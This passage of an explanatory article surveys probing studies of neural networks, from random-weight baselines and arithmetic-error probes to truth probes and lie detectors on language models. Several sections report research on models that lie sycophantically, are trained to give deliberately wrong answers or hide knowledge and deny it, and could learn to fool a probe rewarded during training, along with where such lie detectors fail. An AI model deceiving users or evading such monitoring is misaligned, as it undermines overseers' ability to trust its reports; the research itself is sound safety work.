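| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 84.5 | 6.2 |

Probes predicted parts of speech only 0.3 points more accurately from ELMo's second layer than from a network with random weights, and multilayer probes did 0.1 points worse. But selectivity was 10.8 points higher for the second layer. The control score was 75.7% for the untrained network and 65.2% for the second layer, so word identities were harder to read from the trained layer, and its probe had to rely more on something else. Hewitt and Liang conclude that this must have emerged from training.

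For grammatical dependencies, probes show a gain from training of almost ten points at the first layer, even without a control task. Memorising the vocabulary helps much less here than it does for parts of speech, because most words have one usual part of speech, but the word a noun depends on varies from sentence to sentence. Random-weight baselines are therefore likely to be high for concepts that follow closely from single parts of the input and lower for concepts that depend on how the parts combine.

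### Nineteen checkpoints of a language model

Comparing trained and untrained networks does not show what happens during training. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* follows 12 concepts through 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and the larger Pythia-1B, two language models trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The concepts include a word's frequency, its part of speech and the kind of thing a noun names. The first checkpoint comes after one training step, so its weights are not strictly random, but one step changes them very little.

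Control scores barely changed between step 1 and step 143,000. Selectivity therefore rose almost entirely because the probes read the real concepts better, which supports attributing the rise to training.

The study also shows why selectivity should not replace the raw scores. For two grammatical concepts, including the distance between a word and the word it depends on, selectivity was negative at every checkpoint, even though the readouts improved steadily. This happened because memorising random word labels was easier than working out the grammar. For concepts based on word frequency, selectivity sometimes exceeded 1, the score of a perfect probe. The test items were all new to the probes, so the control probes did worse than a constant guess, and subtracting their negative scores inflated selectivity.

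Another test compared probe readouts with the model's behaviour. The probe had to predict from the start of a sentence whether the next verb would be singular or plural, in sentences where at least one noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and the verb. Always choosing the more common answer gives 66.9% accuracy, and a rule based only on the last word before the verb gives 84.7%. The probe on Pythia-410M reached 93% after about 1,000 steps, so roughly eight points of its score required information beyond the last word. The probe's selectivity rose fastest around step 297, while the model's preference for grammatical sentences improved fastest around step 1,414. The concept seems to have become decodable well before the output reflected it, but the exact gap is uncertain because the two tests used different sentences.

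Word frequency showed the opposite pattern. Pythia-410M's predictions were closest to plain word frequencies at training step 256, then moved away from them as the model made more use of context. Probes could still decode word frequency just as well afterwards. A concept can therefore remain decodable even as the model's output reflects it less.

The main aim of the study was to find out when training acts on a concept. At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the model's prediction error, and what share of this sensitivity lay along the directions that the probe used. In a space of d dimensions, k random directions would capture a share of k/d on average. If the probe's directions capture a share π, the enrichment is

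log₂(π / (k/d)).

Pythia-410M has 1,024 dimensions and the part-of-speech probe uses 15 directions, so random directions would capture about 1.5%. A share of 3% would give an enrichment of 1. The study then subtracts the control probe's enrichment and calls the result Concept Energy.

Concept Energy's first clear peak came before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 in Pythia-1B. But the order depends a good deal on how the timing of Concept Energy is defined. The step by which half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated came before the steepest rise for only 4 concepts in each model.

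The same probe supplied both the directions and the decodability curve, so an accident in fitting it could have affected both. To check this, the researchers split the part-of-speech training sentences for Pythia-410M into two halves of about 88,000 words each and fitted a separate probe to each half. They took the directions from one half and the decodability curve from the other, then swapped the halves. The timing barely changed. In one pairing, the peak fell at step 421 and the steepest rise at step 382, a gap of less than half the interval between checkpoints. In 23 of 24 layers, both halves placed the peak at the same checkpoint.

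This makes it unlikely that the timing for parts of speech is an artefact of reusing one probe. But part of speech was the only concept in Pythia-410M whose peak and rise also coincided in the main analysis. Nobody repeated the check for the 11 concepts whose peak came first, so the check doesn't independently confirm the study's main finding.

### Interpreting randomly initialised transformers

Recent language models are transformers, which combine information across words differently from ELMo's recurrent layers, but random weights still produce scores above chance. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in individual dimensions of the activations and repeats the search on random-weight copies of three models.

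| Model | Random weights | Trained | Candidates above 0.75 with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 11 of 175 |

A score of 0.5 would be chance. The paper attributes scores above that to similarities between the representations of words at the input, which partly survive the random layers. A search without labels found only one feature in the three random models, and it responded to an incoherent set of words that included "widely", "itched" and "installed". Training clearly made a difference here, but a score of 0.68 for Mistral would not be evidence that it had. Each random model came from a single seed, so the table doesn't show how much the baseline varies.

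Other measures fail to separate trained models from random ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to extract features from Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights and from copies with randomised weights. In a common test of such features, a classifier uses a written explanation of each feature to predict whether the feature's concept appears in a text. The scores for trained and random models were similar.

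The two studies measured different things, so this result does not contradict the search in single dimensions. A feature that responds to one particular word is easy to explain, and a random network can pass word identities along. High scores on such a test may therefore show that the features are simple without showing that the model learned them. Sparse autoencoders use no concept labels, so the result doesn't transfer directly to mapping networks. It is still a reason to run the random baseline, even when the results look meaningful to a person.

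### Three comparisons to report

Anyone who claims that a main network represents a concept should report three comparisons alongside the mapping network's score, all using the same labelled examples and test inputs.

1. A raw-input baseline is a probe trained directly on the input, like the linear model that barely beat guessing on the train pictures. If the baseline is already high, the concept was easy to read before the network did anything.
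2. A random-weight baseline is a mapping network trained on an untrained copy of the main network. The copy needs the same design, and the mapping network needs the same choice of layers and the same search for useful activations, because a search through 10,000 random activations may find some lucky ones. Several random seeds would show how much the result varies. For language models, the report should also state whether the word representations at the input were random or trained. Repeating the comparison with fewer labels is worthwhile, since Zhang and Bowman's trained networks pulled clearly ahead only then.
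3. A control task measures how far a shortcut would take the probe. Pictures have no equivalent of a repeated word, so the control has to fit the material. For traffic signs, one could give each class of sign a random yes-or-no label, to test whether a probe for "red background" might just be recognising the class. For "war train", one could shuffle the concept labels among the type A pictures, so that only the train's type remains useful. With the proportions assumed earlier for war trains, a control probe could still score about 95%, so a score of 97% on the real labels would be only a small improvement.

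## Correct sums in the activations of a model that answers wrongly

If a generally accurate network gets one input wrong, a probe might help locate the fault. The train experiments did not test this. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) tested it on addition, where a computer can check every answer.

Sun and colleagues mainly studied Gemma 2 2B IT, a small Google language model with 26 layers. It writes numbers one digit at a time, starting here with the hundreds digit. On 319,972 sums of two three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000, it got 3,329 wrong, or about 1%. All but one of these wrong answers had the wrong hundreds digit, so the researchers probed only for that digit, using the activations at the equals sign, just before the model writes its answer.

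A random sample of sums would have contained hardly any mistakes, so the researchers assembled 800 sums, about half of which the model had answered wrongly. They used 560 to train the probes and 240 to test them. On this set, a probe that copied the model's digit would give the true digit only about half the time.

### Reading a digit from a line or a circle

A hundreds digit can take many values, so a single yes-or-no classifier was not enough. The researchers tried four designs, with h again standing for the activations of one layer:

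- The linear probe computes w·h + b and rounds the result to the nearest whole number.
- The logistic probe has a separate list of weights for each digit, computes a weighted sum with each list, and picks the digit with the largest sum.
- The multilayer probe does the same after a hidden layer of 512 units.
- The circular probe computes two weighted sums, treats them as the coordinates of a point, and converts the point's angle θ into a digit with the formula 10·θ/2π. An angle of 252 degrees is seven tenths of a full turn, so it gives the digit 7.

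Every probe design was trained separately at each layer, once to predict the hundreds digit of the model's own answer and once to predict that of the correct sum. Except in the linear design, the probes for the model's own digit became more accurate with depth and levelled off at about 92% in the last four or five layers. The probes for the correct digit followed a similar course and also passed 90%. Since the model got about half of the sums wrong, a probe with 90% accuracy must have been right on roughly 80% of those, even if it made no mistakes on the rest.

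The linear probe did badly at every layer. In the deeper layers, the activations for different digits form clusters in a rough circle, and a position along a straight line can't give the order of points on a circle. If the ten digits were evenly spaced in order around the circle, for example, 2 and 8 would fall at the same point along the line from 0 to 5. The logistic probe, a linear classifier, can still decode the digit because it only has to separate each cluster from the others with flat boundaries.

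### Does the probe do the addition itself?

Sun and colleagues consider two explanations for the correct digits. One is that the model represents the right answer internally and then fails to output it. The other is that the activations contain the two numbers to be added, and the probe learns to add them. If the probe does the addition, its success has little to do with the model's errors, because a probe could do the same with any network that passed the two numbers along.

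To decide between these explanations, Sun and colleagues trained multilayer probes on layer 5 to read the digits of the two numbers. Accuracy ranged from 88% for the tens digit of the first number to 100% for the ones digit of the second. But probes could read the result accurately only from much deeper layers. Sun and colleagues argue that if the probes could add, they should have been able to give the result as soon as the two numbers were available.

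This is good evidence that the probe does not do the whole sum itself. The circular probe adds to that evidence, because it uses only two weighted sums and did about as well as the probe with 512 hidden units. The linear probe's failure is also informative, because a weighted sum can add. If two activations held the values 327 and 471, weights of 0.01 and a constant of −0.5 would give 7.48, which rounds to the correct hundreds digit. The linear probe never managed anything like this, so the activations probably did not hold the numbers in such a simple form.

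But the probe could still finish a sum that the model has half done. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, probed LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a larger language model, and found the layout of the sum in early layers, digit sums and carries in middle layers, and the result only in deeper layers. If Gemma works similarly, a probe on a deep layer may receive the sum of the hundreds digits and some indication of a carry, leaving it only the last step. A test at layer 5 cannot exclude this, because those intermediate quantities don't exist yet at that point.

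Sun and colleagues accept that their evidence does not establish that the model cleanly represents the correct answer. They think it more plausible that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result, which the model may not fully use. A control task could test how much of the arithmetic the probes do themselves. For example, one could train the same probes to give the hundreds digit of the difference between the two numbers, which the model does not need for addition. If they succeeded, the probes would have to be doing some of the arithmetic.

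### When the tens digits add up to nine

The kind of sum that a model gets wrong also affects what the probe's success means. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that language models look only one digit ahead when they add. To write the hundreds digit, a model would then use the tens digits but not the ones. This is usually enough to get the hundreds digit right. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so there is a carry into the hundreds whatever the ones digits are. But in 147 + 255, they add up to 9, so whether there is a carry depends on the ones digits.

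Baeumel and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and an earlier Gemma model with seven billion weights, both of which write one digit at a time. Both models predicted the hundreds digit poorly when the tens digits added up to 9, and well otherwise. Just before the models wrote the hundreds digit, linear probes read the ones digit of the result with less than 24% accuracy at every layer.

This makes it harder to argue that the model has a correct answer it fails to output. If a model doesn't use the ones digits, it doesn't compute the correct hundreds digit of 147 + 255, so a probe that outputs the correct digit must compute it from other information.

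This can't be the full explanation, though, because Gemma 2 2B IT makes too few mistakes. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that looking one digit ahead would give 97.4% accuracy on the hundreds digit, but they treat all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely, when 10 of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9. A model that guessed the carry in those cases would be wrong on about 5% of random sums, while Gemma 2 2B IT is wrong on 1%. Even if all its errors fall in this group, it gets around nine in ten of these sums right. Some information about the ones digits must therefore affect the hundreds digit, which fits the suggestion of partial and noisy information rather well. A later version of *The Lookahead Limitation* also tests Gemma-2-2B and reports that targeted interventions revealed a circuit that passes on the carry from the next digit.

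The same pattern of errors would give a probe a shortcut. Suppose all of Gemma's mistakes occur when the tens digits add up to 9. In the balanced set, this would be true of every wrongly answered sum but only about a tenth of the others. A probe that flagged every such sum as an error would be right about 95% of the time, without any information about the answer. Sun and colleagues could rule out this shortcut by testing only on sums whose tens digits add up to 9, half of them answered correctly.

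Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, used a stricter design, training most of the probes without any examples in which the model answered wrongly. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name Bob appeared. In the addition task, the model had to judge whether a displayed sum was correct, and with Bob it learned to accept totals whose first digit was one too high. The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's.

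They measured the share of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance that a probe recovered:

(AUROC of the probe − AUROC of the floor) / (AUROC of the ceiling − AUROC of the floor).

On average over the tasks, the best method recovered 89% of the gap between the floor, a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling, a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. When trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75% on average and 81% for addition. These probes could not have learned when the model tends to fail. But Mallen and colleagues had trained the models to give wrong answers to questions they could otherwise answer, whereas Gemma's mistakes may come from a calculation that never reached the right result.

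### Flagging and correcting mistakes

A probe can help catch errors even if it does part of the addition itself. Sun and colleagues built several error detectors. Some used one probe to predict the model's digit and another to predict the correct digit, and reported an error when the two predictions differed. Another was a single multilayer classifier trained to predict whether the model's digit was right. In the deeper layers, most detectors were over 90% accurate and some approached 95%, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer. The single classifier does not need a representation of the correct sum, since signs of a difficult carry might be enough.

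The researchers then applied detectors trained on plain sums to school word problems that require only addition. When the model wrote each calculation in its reasoning as an equation, the detectors were still around 85% accurate, so they had learned more than the format of the original prompts. When the model could phrase its steps freely, the best detector reached only 72%. There, probes read the model's own digit with up to 87% accuracy but the true digit with at most 69%, so the readout of the correct answer seems more fragile.

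To correct mistakes, the researchers ran the single classifier on layer 25 for 685 calculation steps. Whenever it flagged a step, they added a sentence such as "That step looks suspicious" and made the model redo the calculation. The classifier flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. The two most successful wordings corrected 21 of the 178 flagged errors (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps intact. If about half of the 685 steps were wrong, the classifier missed nearly half of the errors, and the procedure repaired about 6% of all errors.

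Errors would be rarer in ordinary use. The model got 94.1% of its properly formatted steps right, so at the same detection rates, about two in three flags would be false alarms. These would do little more than add time, as long as the model repeated its correct answers. The larger weakness is that the model failed to correct most flagged errors on a second attempt. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found in *The Validation Gap* that smaller language models compute sums and check them in separate parts of the network, which may explain why they miss even simple errors.

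### Labels from a causal test

In the addition study, the label is the true digit of the sum, which can be calculated by adding the numbers. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) instead trained probes on multiplication with labels that describe how the model reached its answer. They wanted to know whether a model that writes out a long multiplication uses those steps or recalls the answer directly.

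For 62 × 79, the model writes the partial products 558 and 4,340, then their total, 4,898. The researchers obtained a label for each problem as follows:

1. Replace the first partial product with a wrong number, at most 9 higher or lower, and let the model write the total again.
2. Restore it and do the same with the second partial product.
3. If the new total exactly matches the altered numbers in either test, label the problem as "follows the steps". Otherwise, label it as "recalls the answer".

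If 561 replaces 558, for example, a model that follows the steps writes 4,901, while one that recalls the answer still writes 4,898. The linear probe predicts the result of this test from the activations just before the model writes the total in its original solution.

Across three language models and three tasks, including this one, the probes were 83% to 91% accurate on new examples. For multiplication, always giving the more common label would score between 60% and 66%. High accuracy here means the activations help predict how the model would respond to a change in its written work. The probe can't reach this accuracy by doing the multiplication, because knowing that 62 × 79 is 4,898 does not reveal whether the model would have followed a false partial product.

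The probe could still use a different shortcut. A model may recall the answers to easy problems and work through the others, so a probe that detects difficulty or confidence would also score well. Hong and colleagues therefore compared cases where the model followed the steps to a wrong answer with cases where it recalled a correct one. For Gemma-2-9B, the probe's average score for "follows the steps" was 0.595 in the first group and 0.496 in the second. For Qwen3-8B, the scores were 0.585 and 0.340. A probe that detected only correctness would have scored the second group higher. But the gap for Gemma is small, and an average close to 0.5 suggests that the probe often failed to classify correctly recalled answers clearly.

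The labels can also be wrong, because a model that uses the altered partial product but makes a slip in the final addition counts as recalling the answer. Hong and colleagues compared the causal labels with a measure of how strongly the model attends to the partial products while writing the total. The two agreed on 65% to 78% of problems. The lowest figure is for Qwen3-8B, where labeling every problem "follows the steps" would give about the same agreement, so the attention measure adds little support there. Because the test alters the written text, it does not establish that the activations the probe reads determine whether the model follows the steps or recalls the answer.

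The researchers later trained the models with a reward for agreement between the written working and the probe's verdict. This could have taught a model to produce activations that led to the rewarded verdict while still recalling its answers. To check, the researchers again corrupted the partial products, in problems where the verdict and the written working began to agree only after training. The corruption changed the output in 29.0% of these problems before training and 72.0% afterwards, so the models had largely begun to use the steps they wrote.

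## Truth probes on language models of different sizes

The digit of a sum is a narrow concept that a computer can label. Truth applies to statements on every subject, so researchers have to train a truth probe on the few subjects where they are sure of the labels and hope it works on the rest. Transfer to new subjects is therefore the main test of a truth probe, and researchers have investigated in several studies whether it improves as language models become larger or more capable.

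### Cities, Spanish words and numbers

Marks and Tegmark (*The Geometry of Truth*, 2023) compared three models from Meta's LLaMA-2 family, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights (7B, 13B and 70B). They used "truth" to mean only the correctness of simple factual claims, and used templates to build sets of statements about facts the models were very likely to know. The table lists four of these sets and, for each, the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the 70B model assigned to its text.

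| Template | Correlation of truth with probability |
|---|---|
| The city of … is in … | 0.85 |
| The city of … is not in … | −0.63 |
| The Spanish word … means … | 0.95 |
| The Spanish word … does not mean … | −0.89 |

The negative correlations help show whether a probe detects truth or only probable text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model ranks France as the most probable country, which would make the sentence false. A probe that detected probable text would therefore do badly on the negated sets.

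Two more sets, of 1,980 statements each, compare numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"). Other sets join two statements about cities with "and" or "or", and three messier sets come from earlier research. Marks and Tegmark showed the models one statement at a time, with no question attached, and recorded the activations at its final punctuation mark.

### A probe made from two averages

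Their preferred probe needs almost no training. Let μ⁺ be the average of the activations over the true statements and μ⁻ the average over the false ones. The difference-of-means probe is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ and p = sigmoid(θ·h),

where h is the list of activations for a new statement, after subtracting the average over the whole set.

An ordinary linear probe can find a different direction from the difference of means. Suppose there are two activations, with true statements at (1, 0) on average and false ones at (−1, 0), and an unrelated feature, such as sentence length, adds the same amount s to both activations. The difference of means is (2, 0), which is the direction in which truth moves the activations. But a probe that uses this direction makes mistakes, because a true statement with s = −1.5 lies at (−0.5, −1.5) and gets a negative score. The weights (1, −1) cancel s and classify every statement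 correctly, so fitting a linear probe for accuracy would favor them, although truth doesn't move the activations in that direction.

Marks and Tegmark therefore corrected the probe to p = sigmoid(θ·Σ⁻¹h) for statements from the set used in training. Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how the activations vary together among statements with the same label. In the example, the correction turns the weights towards (1, −1). They used θ alone for statements from other sets. On the two larger models, the probe was about as accurate as other probes, and using it to edit the activations usually changed the model's answers more than using the others did.

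### Transfer in three sizes of model

The most striking transfer was from numbers to Spanish. Probes trained only on statements comparing the sizes of two numbers classified the statements about Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy on both the 13B and the 70B model. This held for the difference of means, logistic regression (the usual linear probe), and a method that uses no truth labels. All three methods transferred less well on the 7B model, where the difference of means did worst.

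Marks and Tegmark also plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most. In the 7B model, the number statements clustered by superficial features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, both kinds of statement separated in the same direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models represent surface features and that larger ones add more abstract features, possibly including truth.

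In between, a model may represent something like "these two things are closely associated". Paris and France are closely associated in both the true sentence "Paris is in France" and the false sentence "Paris is not in France", so a probe trained on both kinds of sentence can't rely on association. Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer, except that the difference-of-means probe trained on cities and their negations did poorly on the 70B model. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this exception.

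The 13B model went through a similar progression from layer to layer. City statements and their negations separated in opposite directions in early layers, then at right angles, and finally in the same direction. If a small model reaches the shared direction in a later layer than a large one, comparing them at one layer each will make the small model look worse than it is. More generally, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) find in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that truth directions depend strongly on the layer and emerge earlier for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks.

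### Statements with "not"

The best-known objection to truth probes, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), came a few months before *The Geometry of Truth*. In it, Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's probe, a small network with three hidden layers, for LLaMA 30b, which has 33 billion weights. They trained the probe on several topics and tested it on another, then on negated versions of the same statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives accuracy on scientific facts before each slash and on companies after it.

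| Layer (of 60) | Plain statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after wider training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.810 / 0.742 | 0.373 / 0.431 | 0.601 / 0.596 |
| 56 | 0.821 / 0.766 | 0.373 / 0.460 | 0.568 / 0.629 |
| 60 | 0.826 / 0.722 | 0.408 / 0.555 | 0.526 / 0.567 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would get about half of them right, and five of the six probes in the middle column did worse than that. The wider training added the plain versions of the tested statements and some negated statements about the other topic. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned some feature that merely coincides with truth in the training sets.

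They also tested contrast-consistent search, a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It pairs each statement x⁺ with its negation x⁻ and trains a probe to minimise the average of

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second pushes them towards 0 and 1. On LLaMA 30b the probes met both conditions almost perfectly, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. The probe at layer 56 had learned to detect the word "not", with an average output of 0.990 for sentences without a negation and 0.012 for sentences with one.

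*Truth is Universal* (2024) offers a geometrical explanation for the failure on negations. It finds two truth directions, a general one, t_G, which always points from false to true, and one that depends on polarity, t_P, which points from false to true in plain statements but from true to false in negated ones. In simplified form, the activations are

h = τ·t_G + τ·q·t_P,

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and q is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Training on plain statements alone yields the direction t_G + t_P. If the two directions are at right angles, the probe's score for a negated statement is τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²). When t_P is the longer of the two, this has the wrong sign, and the probe does worse than chance. A probe trained on a good mixture of both kinds can find t_G instead.

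Accuracy stayed low even when Levinstein and Herrmann included negated statements in their wider training. But for the scientific facts they added only 550 negations to about 16,000 plain statements, roughly 3% of the total, so continuing to use t_P barely reduced the probe's accuracy on the training data. They also read only three layers, all near the output, whereas later studies mostly found truth easiest to read nearer the middle. Their results are strong evidence against the probes they tested, but much weaker evidence that LLaMA 30b has no general truth direction.

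In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to the model instead. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested the probes on the negations. The table shows how many topics the probes passed on.

| Model | Topics passed |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, with and without chat training | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, with and without chat training | 4 of 6 |
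| Llama-3.1-8B, with and without instruction training | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The ranking fits the idea that more capable models represent truth more consistently. In the formula, t_G would have to be longer than t_P in the best model for even a one-sided training set to give a usable probe. The two replies are compatible because the training statements matter less when the model's general direction is strong.

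However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a pass, so a probe that ranked statements at random would pass on about three of the six topics. Passing on four could easily be luck, though passing on none or all six is unlikely to be. They also tested four kinds of probe on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, using statements about one topic. Three scored 0.50 to 0.52 and the difference of means scored 0.58, while all four scored 1.0 on the trained model. Training clearly made truth decodable on that topic, but the 0.58 from the random network would also have counted as a pass.

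### Where transfer fails on newer models

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of truth on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct: truth by definition, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. Linear probes trained on any one of these transferred well to the others. These kinds of truth cover a wider range than cities and Spanish words, so the result supports the view that large models have fairly general truth directions.

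The same probes failed on sycophantic lies. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with an invented biography of an expert who preferred a particular answer. If the model changed its answer to agree with the expert, they counted the new answer as a lie. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these lies, close to guessing.

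Truth probes can also fail to transfer between tasks when no lying is involved. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trains linear probes to judge answers on different tasks and finds that they generally don't transfer, except between some related tasks. The probes' directions are nearly at right angles to each other, and the activations they rely on hardly overlap. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) makes the inputs less and less like the training data and argues that truthfulness representations depend on superficial resemblance to that data.

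Ying and colleagues object that the angle between two probes can be misleading. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 activations per layer, but in their data nearly all the variation lay along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can differ wildly in the remaining directions without this affecting any verdict. They therefore weight the comparison of probes a and b by the covariance Σ of the test data:

similarity = (a·Σb) / √((a·Σa)(b·Σb)).

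This predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), compared with 0.56 for the ordinary angle. But the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a probe's scores closely follow those of another probe that already works on that data, it has to work too. The result is a good reason to distrust the ordinary angle, but it doesn't explain why transfer fails.

A probe trained on all the sets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions exist but are hard to find from one topic, which doesn't quite follow. If truth in topic A moved the activations only along a, and truth in topic B only along b, the direction a + b would work for both topics even though they shared nothing. In its simplest form, though, this explanation allows only one direction that works for every topic. The researchers found five, all at right angles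 to one another, so the topics may well have more in common than the explanation assumes. Finding five also makes "the truth direction" a misleading phrase.

### Truth, common assertion or the expected answer

A highly accurate truth probe may be detecting any of at least three things: whether the statement is true, whether most text asserts it, or what the model is about to say.

Marks and Tegmark addressed the second possibility by training probes on text that had nothing to do with facts and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes worked on the Spanish statements, where truth and probability nearly coincide, but did worse than chance on some sets where the two conflict. The truth probes must therefore detect something beyond how probable the text is.

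This doesn't rule out that the probes detect what is commonly believed rather than what is true, as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge. "Paris is not in France" is improbable text, and nobody believes it either. Levinstein and Herrmann list many such alternatives to truth, including "true and easy to verify online" and "accepted by the scientific community". Separating them from truth requires statements that most people get wrong, and the labels for these are often disputed too. The scientific facts in their data included the claim that humans have five senses, which many people would accept but a physiologist would not. Training on such labels may favor a probe that detects common belief. Contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels, can't distinguish truth from "true and commonly believed" either, because the probabilities of that property and its negation also add up to 1.

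*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) identifies three flawed assumptions in existing methods and proposes a probe with more than two classes, so that it doesn't have to label every statement true or false. This helps with vague statements, but the label "true" could still mean "commonly believed".

There is some evidence on how a truth direction could arise from text alone. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. Telling true statements from false ones helps such a model predict what comes next. But recognising reliable kinds of text would help just as much, and in real data the two may be hard to separate, because an encyclopedia and a conspiracy theory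 forum differ in style as well as accuracy.

The third possibility, that a probe reads what the model is about to say, matters most for catching lies. Marks and Tegmark's models were not answering a question, so their probes could not read off an answer. In a conversation, a model usually gives the answer it represents as correct, so a probe trained on such cases can't distinguish what the model represents as correct from what it is about to say. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) demonstrates this for a model whose prescribed answer depends on whether it deals with an ally or a rival. Probes trained only where the model complied could not tell the truth from the prescribed answer, and tests on more examples of the same kind did not reveal the problem. A probe trained on a mixture that included labelled rival cases recovered the truth in the final layer with an AUROC of 1.000. The study covers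 a narrow task, and the successful probe also had more training data.

Ying and colleagues set truth against expectation in another way, by telling the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and then giving it true and false statements. They labelled the true statements as lies because those break the expectation. A probe that tracked factual truth should get nearly everything backwards, with an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked expectation should score near 1. The probes scored about 0.55, so under this instruction they tracked neither. The probe trained on all the sets together succeeded, but only by giving opposite verdicts on the same true statement depending on the instruction, so it was not detecting factual truth. Poulis and colleagues likewise found that even a simple instruction to judge correctness changes the truth directions and how well probes generalise.

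Role-play makes this still harder. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three language models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. This suggests that some earlier successes depended on differences between the prompts. For example, if every lie follows an instruction to lie, a probe can score well by detecting the instruction.

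### What the size of a model measures

The number of weights is part of a model's design and measures how much the model could store and compute. How much it has learned also depends on its training text, how long it was trained and any further training. In the LLaMA-2 family, the larger models are also more capable, so Marks and Tegmark's comparison cannot show whether transfer depends on size itself or on how much the model has learned.

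Size and capability do not always match across model families. In Bao and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B passed on as many topics as Llama-2-13B, an older model with over 50% more weights. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) cite a ranking of general capability that puts a Qwen model with 2 billion weights above Llama 3.3 70B. They compared the performance of lie detectors with a capability index instead of size, on 31 models with between 2 billion and about a trillion weights. The models answered trivia questions under instructions to be honest or to lie. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so the more capable models did not benefit simply from knowing more answers.

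All four detectors, including two kinds of probe, worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This is the broadest evidence that readouts improve with capability. But the lies and the honest answers came with different instructions, so part of the trend could be due to more capable models representing an instruction to lie more clearly.

Cooney and colleagues measured this trend only on lies told under instructions, so it may not hold for lies that models have learned in training. To test learned lies, they trained 13 versions of two Qwen models with 27 billion weights to hide something. One version assumed that the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating her sentences into French, but denied knowing her gender when asked. For a probe trained on true and false facts, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy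 on honest answers) fell from 0.85 on the trivia lies to 0.52 on the learned lies, barely better than guessing. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the activations still contained some signal, but the threshold for classifying an answer as a lie no longer worked well. A second probe used the model's activations as it answered "did you lie?", and its balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

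Further training can change how well a probe works even when the model's size stays the same. Ying and colleagues compared base models, trained only to predict text, with the chat models made by training them further to be useful assistants. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The ninefold difference in size had almost no effect on these results.

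Training length also matters, at least in a very small model. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model that first memorised individual facts in a few steps, then took much longer to learn to separate true from false along a line. A large model whose training stopped early might therefore recall many facts but lack a general truth direction. To separate the effects of size and training length, researchers could train models of several sizes on the same text in the same order, run the same truth probes on their checkpoints, and compare large models from early in training with small ones from the end.

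## Accurate probes on photographs that detect the wrong thing

A probe on an image network may react to the grass around a horse instead of the horse, much as a lie detector may react to the instruction to lie. The problem is easier to investigate in photographs because researchers can see the grass and replace it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did this for 148 kinds of object and concluded that accuracy alone is an unreliable guide to what a probe detects.

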